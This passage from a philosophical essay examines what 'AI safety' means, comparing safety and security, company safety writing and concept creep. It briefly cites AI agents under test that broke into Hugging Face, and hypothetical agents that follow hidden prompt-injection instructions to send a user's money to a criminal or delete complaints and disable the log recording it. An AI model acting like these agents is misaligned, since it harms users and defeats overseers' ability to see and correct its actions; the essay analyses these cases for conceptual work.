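The phishing example is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument that, with a few exceptions, "we have to specify a particular context" before we can ask a meaningful question about AI safety. They conclude from this that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites stop phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.

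They make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns biology in general, so the only way to guarantee that a model never helps him is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context himself, so even a model that never produced a falsehood could help him. This tactic works well. In research they cite, true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to make people hesitant about vaccines. In both cases the model lacks the information that would show the request is harmful, and the person asking can withhold it.

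The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and some other failures. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is wrong to produce whatever anyone does with it, and they think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on bad medical or legal advice. So their argument applies much better to the defrauded man than to the woman with the medication. We can find out whether the chatbot endangers her by asking it about her medicine and checking the answers, but to find out whether it endangers him, we need to know who else is using it and how good his bank is at spotting forgeries.

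Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety is sometimes a property of the model, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they don't think testing or training models is useless. Also, the fact that it makes sense to intervene on a model doesn't show that safety is a property of the model. Fitting a car with better brakes can be the best way to make a street safer, even though the street's safety isn't a property of the brakes.

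A better reply appeals to dispositions, meaning how a thing would behave under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even when it is wrapped in paper, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model might tend to delete all of a user's files when she asks it to "clean up my desktop", one of the Model Spec's examples of a misaligned goal. The model has this tendency wherever it runs, even on a machine with no files. As systems become more autonomous, OpenAI expects reliability and trust to depend more on dispositions such as avoiding bad surprises and staying within the limits that the user has agreed to.

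A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes the related point that a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard is exactly as safe as it would be with the same rod and no standard. This seems right, but it shows only that safety doesn't depend on whether a standard exists. The commenter has already specified that the rod is for a particular part of a car, and the same rod might be useless in a bridge.

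A model's dispositions always matter to its safety, but they don't guarantee it in every setting. Cyanide is poisonous even in a sealed jar, though the jar can be safe to carry. Similarly, a model can have a dangerous disposition wherever it is used, because one kind of bad behaviour is enough to make it dangerous. To call the model itself safe, we would have to rule out harm in every setting where people might use it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can rule out harm from misuse of a generally useful model.

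The Hugging Face intrusion fits both views, because explaining it requires knowing about both the agents and their setting. Agents that reliably kept within the limits of their test would not have broken in, and this was not the kind of misuse in which a person hides bad intentions from a model. But the same agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no outside connection.

### How three companies write about safety

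The companies that decide on these risks also do much of the public writing about AI safety. De, Lima and Zou studied 75 documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these companies because their chatbots are widely used, and searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", finishing their collection by July 2025. Just over half of the documents were updates, such as announcements of new policies or committees, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. They used critical discourse analysis, which involves labelling passages by subject and then by how the subject is presented, and asking whose power that presentation supports.

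De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely, writing that users should follow the rules and report problems, governments should provide guidance, and everyone should collaborate. But they did not make clear in their documents who would have to answer for an actual harm. The companies listed risks ranging from biased answers to biological weapons, and described safety as a continuing process of testing, release and correction. They supported some regulation, though Anthropic wanted it to be "surgical" and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as the proper guardians of AI safety while limiting outside control.

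Of the three roles, this finding mostly concerns the judge. In these documents, the companies speak of protecting users and all humanity, and describe dangers from criminals, careless users and the models themselves, but the companies largely decide what is acceptable. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say" in how it develops, but it offered the gradual release of its products as a way of bringing people into the conversation. That gives people who use the chatbot more of a say than people who don't.

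De and colleagues acknowledge several of their study's limits. They looked only at what three companies publish, so their study doesn't show how people inside the companies make decisions. They didn't test how readers understand the documents, which often refer to models and whole products interchangeably. Their readings are also interpretations. Google, for example, wrote that a few uses of AI could change society so much that letting companies set the standards would be undemocratic. De and colleagues think Google strengthened its authority over ordinary uses by calling these exceptional. One could also read Google's statement as a real concession.

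De and colleagues also began with a broad idea of safety that includes inclusion, transparency and accountability, and they deliberately collected documents that never use the word "safety". This limit matters more for the question of concepts, because it means their results can't show that the companies use "safety" in this broad sense, or in any special sense of their own. The study didn't compare the companies with other industries either. Airlines and hospitals may spread responsibility just as widely when they write about safety, and nobody takes that to mean they have a different concept of it.

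### Different concepts or different people?

Passing a company's checks is evidence that a model is safe, but it isn't what "safe" means. The companies talk about safety as what they do before and after a release, so a pluralist could still argue for a second concept, in which "a safe model" just means one that has been through the company's procedures. The sentence "The model passed every check and turned out to be unsafe" would then be a contradiction, but OpenAI accepts that such things happen. In one of the documents in the study, it admits that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and that it can't predict all the ways people will abuse its technology.

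These cases are therefore better evidence for one relation with different fillings than for several concepts. The users, the strangers and Hugging Face can all suffer harm in the same sense. When a refusal protects one of them but leaves another worse off, their interests conflict, but "safe" means the same thing for both. The schema includes the harm and the threshold, but it also needs to include who causes the harm and who sets the threshold, because much of the argument between users, companies and the public is about those two things. Even if the company is right that its chatbot meets the threshold it chose, the defrauded man may still object that the company had no right to choose a threshold for him.

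## Are safety and security one concept or two?

Many engineers would call the defrauded man's loss a security failure, but would call the same loss a safety failure if his bank's software had caused it by mistake. Many languages use one word for both safety and security, though having two words in English makes it easy to assume that they are two concepts.

### Languages with one word

Spiekermann writes that most languages do not separate safety from security, and gives German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet* as examples. Chinese engineers use *anquan* for both. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) proposes that they keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already has a protective meaning in diplomacy. The Chinese embassy in Peru, for instance, uses it for a joint arrangement with the Peruvian police.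 Zhao rejects *anfang* because Chinese speakers associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Under this proposal, laws and technical standards would keep their present names, and authors could add a note saying which concept they mean.

Zhao mainly argues that reviewers may overlook the threat of attack when one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Suppose the maker of a self-driving car claims to have dealt with every hazard it has identified. An attacker might still get past the check on software updates and install one that changes how the car detects obstacles. If the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask who might attack the car. Zhao also worries that the ambiguous word ends up in forms, databases and course catalogues, where nobody is present to explain what it meant.

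This is plausible, but Zhao gives only a hypothetical car as an example, not a real review that went wrong in this way. Having two words also doesn't guarantee that engineers will avoid such mistakes. British engineers have always had both words, yet Netkachova and Bloomfield still had to warn them in *Security Informed Safety* not to assume that a safety system with no outside connection is immune to attack.

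Zhao thinks Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to explain it again each time. His proposal depends on this, since readers must already be able to grasp the distinction to adopt a new word for it. Writers can also make up for a missing word with a phrase. The French paper *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) uses *sécurité innocuité*, literally something like "harmlessness security", for safety in particular.

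Alternatively, *anquan* may be one word with two senses. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic study that paraphrases each word in simple terms meant to translate into any language, separates two meanings of *anquan*. It also finds that concepts of safety and security differ between languages more than many people would expect, so we shouldn't assume that the two Chinese meanings match the two English words. One could repeat the pun test about the chatbot and the passwords with Chinese speakers. If calling both *anquan* in the same sentence sounds odd to them, the word probably has two senses. Otherwise, it may have one broad sense, like "aunt".

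How people use the words "safety" and "security" is better evidence of whether they express one concept or two than the fact that there are two words. "Begin" and "start" are different words, but hardly anyone thinks they express different ideas.

### "Safe" and "secure" in everyday English

*The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) examines how people use the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure" outside technical writing. Its examples came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, according to Boholm's doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*. The study compiled a "behavioural profile" for each word, which records the words and grammatical constructions it appears with, and compared the profiles.

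The thesis describes "safe" and "secure" as partial synonyms. Boholm and colleagues found that everyday use only partly confirms the distinctions specialists make between "risk", "safety" and "security". They also found that these nouns, and the adjectives "safe" and "secure", are widely used in different senses, which they say will make it extremely difficult to give any of them a single definition.

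Two of the three had helped to write the 2006 definition of safety. This is consistent, because that definition was for decisions about technology, but it suggests that even a good definition for engineers may not capture what everybody else means. The finding that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in comparisons fits the 2006 definition better, because that definition was itself a comparison. It also counts against treating any of the three words as all-or-nothing.

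Profiles are limited evidence about meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, yet they appear with many of the same nouns and both have comparatives. Still, it is easy to see from particular phrases that "safety" and "security" are partial synonyms. A safe place is much the same as a secure place, but job security means being likely to keep your job, while job safety means protection from injury or death at work.

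"Safe" can also cover part of what engineers call security. We can call passwords "safe" or "secure" and mean the same thing, but calling a harmless chatbot "secure" instead of "safe" would change the meaning. So engineers who contrast safety with security are not just following the ordinary distinction between the two words.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers disagree about where the boundary between safety and security is. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) already called their relationship "much debated". The most familiar proposal is that safety concerns accidents and security concerns attacks. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (Mühlberg, 2022) says the fundamental question is whether there is an intelligent adversary who means harm and may act in ways the designers never considered.

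*AI Safety vs. AI Security* applies this to AI, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as a system's resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with anything, and the system works when its owners need it.

The paper illustrates the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message:

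*S* = CRC(*m*)

Bob computes the checksum of whatever he receives and compares it with *S*. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will probably differ. But if Eve wants to alter the message, she can compute the right checksum for her own version and send that instead. To stop her, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, which only she and Bob know:

*S* = MAC(*m*, *k*)

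Eve can't compute this without the key. A defence that works well against chance can fail completely against somebody who knows how it works.

This is a good reason to have two groups of specialists, but a weaker reason to think there are two concepts. In both cases, Alice wants Bob to receive what she wrote. Doctors treat bacteria and viruses with different drugs, but "healthy" means the same thing whichever infection the patient has recovered from.

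A deeper difference may be that probability applies to safety but not to security. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that the usual definition of risk, as probability combined with severity, is misplaced for security for this reason. One reason to think so is that a worn part fails at a certain rate, but whether a criminal exploits a flaw in a program depends on what he wants and whether he has found the flaw. A flaw that has been harmless for ten years could cause damage every day from tomorrow. If security has nothing to do with probability, the relational schema, which requires the risk to be below a threshold, can't cover it.

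Rushby, by contrast, thought that the same kind of measure could apply to reliability, safety and security, with only the definition of a failure changing. Insurers can price burglary, even though burglars choose their targets, because there are records of many past burglaries. There is no such record for a newly discovered security flaw, but there is none for a new kind of reactor either. Attackers make probabilities much harder to estimate and quicker to change, which is a large practical difference, but epistemic uncertainty was already a problem for safety.

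### Direct harm and help for others

Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson distinguished safety from security differently in 1992. Roughly, a safety failure harms us directly, while a security failure makes it easier for others to harm us.

*Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) quotes their more exact definitions. A service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources for which its operator is responsible. It is security-critical if its behaviour could cause "relative harm" to those resources but never absolute harm. For example, an army that loses its battle plan is worse off relative to the enemy, even though it has not yet lost any soldiers.

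These definitions don't require an attack. A clerk who leaves the battle plan on a train by mistake has caused a security failure, even if nobody was trying to get it. If security is only the ability to withstand attacks, as Mühlberg says, the clerk's mistake is less clearly a security failure.

The word "never" also oddly means that a hospital pump that can kill a patient cannot be security-critical, however easy it is to hack, because it can cause absolute harm. And since the definitions cover only what the operator is responsible for, a chatbot's effect on a defrauded stranger counts only if the company is responsible for his savings. As with the bridge designer, we would have to settle who is responsible before we could say what kind of failure had happened.

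### Harm by the system and harm to it

Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. Zhao uses the same distinction, taken from Bloomfield and Rushby, but says it is not a complete definition.

Read literally, it makes a flood in a data centre a security matter, even though nobody intended the flood. Some engineers would accept this, and they do apply the word "secure" to systems that merely break down. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) describes an office building during a power cut. The staff must always be able to escape, so the office doors unlock when the power fails ("fail-safe"). Nobody must be able to take secret documents, so the doors of the safes stay locked ("fail-secure"). Even an accidental power cut threatens both requirements.

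The building can meet both requirements because they concern different doors. If people work in the same room as the secret documents and it has only one door, that door has to either open or stay shut. This conflict could arise even if safety and security are one concept, though a pluralist could take it as evidence for two. The requirements protect different parties from different harms, the staff from fire and the owner of the documents from theft, and we saw with the two taxi systems that protecting one party can endanger another without any change in what "safe" means.

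### Three cases for the three lines

Suppose that a man who wants to lose weight quickly tells a chatbot that he is a doctor. The chatbot gives him a dangerous diet that it would otherwise have withheld, and he follows it and falls ill.

A woman asks an AI agent to pay a bill. During the task, the agent reads a web page where a criminal has hidden instructions, and it follows them and sends him the money.

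A company tells another agent to reduce its backlog of complaints. The agent's training has left it with the goal of lowering the number by any means, so it deletes the complaints and switches off the log that would have recorded the deletions.

The three lines classify the cases as follows:

| Case | Accident or attack? | Direct harm or help for others? | Harm by the system or to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
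| The dangerous diet | Safety, because he means no harm | Safety | Safety |
| The hidden instructions | Security | Safety | Both |
| The deleted complaints | Depends on whether the agent counts as an attacker | Safety | Safety, if the agent alone is the system |

Everyone seems to agree about the diet case, but only because of the man's motive. If a poisoner typed the same words to get advice to use on somebody else, it would be a security failure under the accident-or-attack distinction. It would also be one under Burns, McDermid and Dobson's distinction, since the chatbot would be helping someone else do the harm. Classified by the direction of harm, it would still be a safety failure, because the harm is to somebody outside the system. An engineer who reads the conversation afterwards may not know which man typed it, so she couldn't say which kind of failure she had found, although the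 repair would be the same.

People who draw the line by intent also disagree about which intentions matter. *Involving Moral and Ethical Principles in Safety Management Systems* classes something as a security matter only if someone deliberately intends to hurt people physically and damage property. It therefore leaves fraud at work under safety, because the people responsible have other aims and would prefer that nobody noticed. By that standard, the fraudster who took the man's savings would be a safety problem, since he wanted money, not to injure anyone. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by contrast, treats deliberate misuse as a security matter.

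However, its formal definitions don't quite do this. The fraudster asked the chatbot for an ordinary letter. He, at least, intended the harm, so the case seems to fall outside the definition of safety. It also seems to fall outside the definition of security, because he did not attack the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which the paper quotes, would classify the case as a safety problem, because it counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks.

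Engineers call hidden instructions like the criminal's a prompt injection. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes prompt injection as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure, so it might divide the episode into one of each. Anyone who separates the two concepts by the direction of harm would also divide it, since the page first subverts the agent and the agent then harms the woman. Burns, McDermid and Dobson would call it a safety failure because the agent causes direct harm by sending the money away itself. If the agent had instead revealed her password and the criminal had emptied the account, they would call it a security failure. This distinction is odd, because the attack and the loss would be the same in both cases.

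The deleted complaints are the hardest case to classify as an accident or an attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists misaligned objectives under safety because no human is attacking. But an agent that switches off a log behaves much like an attacker. It may be intelligent and purposeful, like Mühlberg's adversary, without wishing anybody harm. The obvious defences, such as limiting what the agent can do and keeping the log out of its reach, are ones that engineers normally use against intruders. The agent is therefore a safety problem if the test is intent to harm, but a security problem if the test is how engineers defend against it.

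Direction has a different difficulty, because it depends on whose system we are talking about. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed somebody outside it, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which was harmed from outside its own system. In such cases safety and security look like lending and borrowing, which are two sides of the same transaction. Someone arguing that they are one concept could use these cases as support, but not every case fits. If a driver's brakes fail on an empty road, that is a safety failure, but there is no second system that failed to keep anything out.

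### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Because so many cases involve both safety and security, some engineers want to deal with the two together. Netkachova and Bloomfield use the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe", which was also in the title of a 2013 paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud. They argue that a safety case, the kind of argument Habli recommends, is incomplete if it ignores attackers. They found that a significant portion of such arguments would have to change. For example, engineers would have to ask whether they can trust each supplier and whether the equipment will still withstand attack in twenty years, when attackers have better tools.

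They would also have to reconsider their safety barriers. If a plant has two barriers that each fail one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, they will fail together about one time in a million. That figure is almost meaningless if an attacker knows how to disable both.

Accidents can undermine security in the same way. Rushby describes a weapon that required many separate secret codes for release. Its designers concluded that the chance of releasing it inadvertently was less than 1 in 2⁴²⁹. But they had programmed the checks so that if a single bit in the computer stuck at zero, every code would pass.

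Improving safety can also make security worse, and vice versa. Many trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which is usually safe. But as Netkachova and Bloomfield point out, this helps an attacker who only wants them to stop. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, add that safety and security professionals assess risk differently and have different cultures, so their requirements can conflict even though their aims are complementary.

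All of this supports having the two groups of engineers work together, but it doesn't show that safety and security are the same thing. Safety can depend on security and still be a different property. Zhao replies to the slogan along these lines, saying that a security problem can defeat an argument for safety without simply being a safety problem. Netkachova and Bloomfield would presumably agree, since they define the two words differently in the same article.

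Taken literally, the slogan means that everything safe is secure. It still allows for secure systems that are unsafe, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the example of a medical system that keeps its data from thieves but harms patients because it is biased. Even the literal claim has exceptions. When somebody on an engineers' mailing list asked how software could be safe but not secure, Palin (2017), in *"Security Risk" and Probability*, answered that it could let people use functions they had no licence for, or look at code they were not supposed to see, which need not hurt anybody.

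Safety and security could still be two forms of one more general concept. Gleirscher and Kugele suggest that both involve "protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent". In security the asset may be information and the agent an attacker, while in safety the asset may be a person and the agent is the system itself. This definition is close to the relational schema but adds the source of danger. It uses "agent" broadly enough to include both burglars and faulty cranes, which is acceptable in a general concept. "Parent" likewise covers mothers and fathers, although "mother" and "father" differ in meaning.

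Rushby reports that engineers had tried something similar in the 1980s, when Jean-Claude Laprie introduced "dependability" as a term that could include reliability, safety and security, partly because words like "reliability" had already taken on specialised meanings. "Safety" could also be the general term if it means protection from harm, and engineers' security would then be one part of it, but this doesn't work if "safety" means protection from accidents. Both uses are common, so "safety" may have a broad sense and a narrow one, as "dog" does. The contradiction test works badly on such words, which could explain why "It's secure, so it's safe in one way" sounds ordinary to some people and confused to others.

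"Security" also has several meanings outside engineering. *Being Sure and Living Well* treats it as a way a person can relate to something good. One version, taken from the philosopher Herington, is the objective probability that she will enjoy that good. In this sense, a worker in a dying industry has little security of income, although nobody is attacking her and no machine has failed. Baldwin's definition, which covers earthquakes, is similarly broad. Security in engineering may therefore be more like safety in engineering than like security in philosophy.

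### What governments call it

In November 2023 the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to Zhao, the government said national security and criminal misuse were central to the institute's mission. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

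Zhao takes the new name to illustrate that the two words are not interchangeable in English. It does suggest that ministers expected people to hear a difference. But the name uses "security" in its political sense, in which the thing to protect is the country, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines security as protecting an AI system from attack. A criminal who gets a chatbot to help him plan a robbery may not be attacking the chatbot. A government can also rename an institute to announce new priorities, or to please a different audience, without taking a view on how many concepts there are.

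The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security" for companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks. The chapter contains separate commitments on safety and on security. The security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The safety measures deal with harm the model might do, including harm by people who misuse it, for instance to make biological weapons. So the distinction is mostly between harm to the model and harm from it, and the code puts under "safety" the kind of misuse that the British government emphasised when it chose the word "security".

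## Has the meaning of AI safety widened until it is no longer one concept?

The British institute listed biased outputs among the matters relevant to safety when it opened in 2023, but dropped bias from its work when it took its new name in 2025. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has mostly widened, and that the word now covers many harms it didn't cover before people applied it to AI. If they are right, an engineer in 1975 and an AI researcher today might express different concepts when they call a system safe, or they might be applying the same concept to very different machines.

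### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Bullying is one of his examples. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. They later included acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or had a more powerful target. Haslam calls this spread to milder cases vertical creep. Psychologists also began to include aggression among adults at work, shunning, and abusive messages online. Haslam calls this spread to new kinds of cases horizontal creep.

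Fearnley and Habli measure how far "safety" has widened from its meaning in safety science, the field behind the engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment. That meaning is essentially Habli's own definition, with "harm" limited to human health, property and the environment. In safety science, "health" has mostly meant freedom from death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

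They find that horizontal creep has added two kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice, meaning harm caused by how institutions treat whole groups, as when a hiring program is biased against women. The discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit included bias and job disruption among the harms to consider. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and included poor working conditions for the people who help produce AI. The second is existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The European Network for AI Safety, for example, describes the field as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI.

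The vertical creep is towards milder harms to mental wellbeing, such as anxiety, loneliness and overdependence on a chatbot. Some researchers now want safety tests to cover users' emotional wellbeing, which is reasonable evidence that they use "safety" for milder harms. Other evidence in the paper is weaker. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which the mental state of over 34.4% of "participants" worsened after they talked to chatbots that play characters, but the participants were simulated users. Even a study of real people would show only that chatbots can harm them, not that the meaning of "safe" has changed. Fearnley and Habli also quote the European Union's AI Act as banning manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm". That wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act as adopted requires "significant harm", which doesn't suggest a lower threshold.

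Fearnley and Habli think the main cause of the creep is the technology. A nuclear plant of the 1970s was largely closed off from the rest of society and followed fixed procedures, so it could go wrong in fairly few ways. A chatbot adapts to each of its millions of users. They also mention causes other writers have proposed for concept creep in general, including a growing sensitivity to risk and campaigners who stretch a term to make their issue seem more serious.

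Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and costs of the change without calling it progress or regress. People who assess a wider range of harms may notice how the harms interact, and where preventing one makes another worse. Developers also have to state in their safety cases which harms they have dealt with and for whom. This second benefit is a little odd, because developers need to explain more only if the word "safety" has become less clear.

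The main drawback of the wider meaning is conflict within the field. John Tasioulas, director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asks us to imagine that the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Other researchers object to including existential risk, partly because they don't want to be associated with longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to the distant future. Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept will be useless in practice if everything becomes a safety issue, but that returning strictly to the old list would miss real harms.

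### Two starting points

Like Fearnley and Habli, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, which says its members are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Fearnley and Habli take this as a sign that safety has widened to include catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take it as a sign that researchers define their field too narrowly, and say that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, AI safety included existential risk from the start, and bias was added later.

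Their evidence for the claim about the phrase is thin. They cite only one undated statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, about the danger of machines whose goals "catastrophically conflict" with ours. Other early uses give the claim some support. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) says that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined "AI Safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". Yampolskiy co-wrote that paper, so he is crediting himself, but it acknowledges that somebody may have used the phrase informally before him and that "Safe AI" goes back at least to 1995. The Lifeboat Foundation, in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), dates the coinage to a 2011 paper subtitled *Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*.

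That paper fits both accounts. Yampolskiy proposed a branch of safety engineering, which is Fearnley and Habli's starting point. But he had in mind machines that could repeatedly improve themselves, which is much closer to where Harding and Kirk-Giannini start. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) likewise describes the field as forming around fears that AI could endanger humans and society at large.

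By 2016, "AI safety" was also being used to cover bias. The 2016 paper's examples of the phrase include a Gizmodo article on the "AI safety rules" of Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. One of those rules was that AI must guard against bias. A headline is weak evidence of how researchers used the phrase, but it shows that a broad use existed within about six years of Yampolskiy's coinage.

The meaning may also have moved back and forth. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British institute, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. The author thinks they wanted to make their work more respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later popularised "AI existential safety" because they thought the original phrase had become diluted. *From Turing's Speculations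 to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, uses this narrower label. According to the essay, "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety again, although it also covers other concerns. This is one insider's recollection, but if it is accurate, people widened the phrase deliberately and some of them then tried to undo the effect, whereas Haslam described a gradual process.

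The baseline also comes from a different group of people. Haslam could compare what psychologists called bullying in the 1970s with what they called bullying later. Fearnley and Habli mostly compare safety engineers with AI researchers and policymakers, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their account includes the shift from safety in general to AI safety. British uses of "football" in 1950 differ greatly from American uses today, but not because the word's meaning crept. To show creep within AI safety, we would need to compare what the same community called safety in, say, 2012 and 2025.

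*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from a similar baseline, the protection of human lives, the environment and critical assets. But it claims that definitions of safety in AI seldom overlap with the "broader meaning" in safety-critical fields, and may contradict it. If so, the AI community replaced the engineers' concept rather than widening it, which would be better evidence for two concepts. The paper objects in particular to assessing an AI system's safety without a context. People can disagree about how to assess safety, though, and still share a concept of it, as in the dispute over whether a model can be safe by itself.

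### A new concept or a longer list?

Even if the list of harms has grown, the meaning of "safe" may not have changed. The definition from safety science combines a rule, that there must be no unacceptable risk of harm, with a list of the harms that count. If the list is part of what "safe" means, adding bias to it changes the meaning. But the list may only record the harms that machines of the time could do, in which case the same rule now covers more harms. Similarly, the word "poison" can apply to a chemical invented last week without changing its meaning.

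Fearnley and Habli's own explanation favours the second reading. They suggest that safety engineers focused on health, property and the environment because older systems were too simple and isolated to do much other damage. If so, the engineers may have been applying the general rule all along.

One test is whether an engineer in 1975 would have called the new cases unsafe. She might well have said so of a machine that talked to lonely people and made them severely depressed, even though she had never had to consider such a thing. She would probably have said the same of a machine that could kill everyone, because safety always covered death, and extinction is the same kind of harm on a vastly larger scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future, and that part does look new.

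Discrimination is harder to explain this way. American lenders already used scoring systems in 1975, a year after Congress passed a law against discrimination in lending. People could see that a lender's methods might be unfair to women, but they generally treated this as a civil rights issue, not a safety issue. New technology therefore can't fully explain why people now call a biased lending program unsafe.

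Even so, it doesn't follow that they have a new concept. Factories polluted rivers long before safety engineers paid much attention to the environment. Engineers later added environmental damage to their assessments because they had come to take it more seriously, but few people would say that they had adopted a new concept of safety. If Möller is right that safety is a thick concept, we should expect its application to change when people's values do.

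Some of the change may be a shift in emphasis rather than a widening. Fearnley and Habli say that safety engineers were not wholly unconcerned with injustice, but treated it as peripheral if they considered it. Treating a peripheral harm as central need not change what the concept covers.

When a word's meaning widens, the word is more likely to end up expressing two concepts if the narrow use survives, as it has with "dog". "Safe" may also express two concepts if some people find "The lending program is safe, but it discriminates" ordinary and others find it contradictory.

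### A proposal to add psychological harm

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft that Fearnley and Habli wrote with eight others, keeps the rule about unacceptable risk and adds psychological harm to the list, but leaves out systemic harm.

Their model is social media regulation. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media, largely out of concern for their mental health. AI systems can do similar damage. In one study the draft cites, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts. Another study is about Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for the British health service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, doctors are left with only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Burnt-out doctors make more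 mistakes, so psychological harm to doctors can lead to physical harm to their patients.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration as well as serious illness. But a chatbot that frustrates people is unsafe only if the risk of harm is also unacceptable.

They use a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in risk assessment, to show that existing methods can handle the addition. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. The causes go on the left, for example poor monitoring by the developer, and the consequences go on the right, including major and minor psychological harm. Measures that could prevent the event, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts, go between the causes and the event. Measures that could limit the damage, such as restricting how long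 a user can talk to the chatbot, go between the event and its consequences.

They doubt that anyone could do this for the erosion of democracy, because it would happen slowly, depend on politics, culture and the economy, and be impossible to detect by testing a chatbot's answers. They therefore place social, political and economic harms under "ethical AI", of which safe AI is only one part.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a weaker reason to leave systemic harm out of the concept of AI safety, because something can be dangerous even if our methods can't measure it. Engineers with no way to assess earthquake risk might reasonably leave it out of their reports, but a house on a fault line would still be unsafe.

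The boundary is also unclear. A woman who loses a job because of a biased hiring program may be badly distressed, so some of the harm from discrimination still counts as psychological harm. The draft notes that people wrongly accused of debt by AI systems, or arrested because of them, have probably suffered psychologically. But if the woman never finds out why she was rejected and soon gets over it, the program may count as safe for her even though she lost the same job. The case of the man whose savings went to a fraudster raises a similar problem. His distress clearly counts, but the loss of his savings might be economic harm and so fall outside safety, unless we count savings as property. Most people would think the main harm to him was losing the money.

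The proposal shows how people can change the list of harms without changing the rule. Someone who wants to add discrimination can argue with Fearnley and colleagues about what belongs on it, and both sides can still mean the same thing by "safe".

### What official documents include

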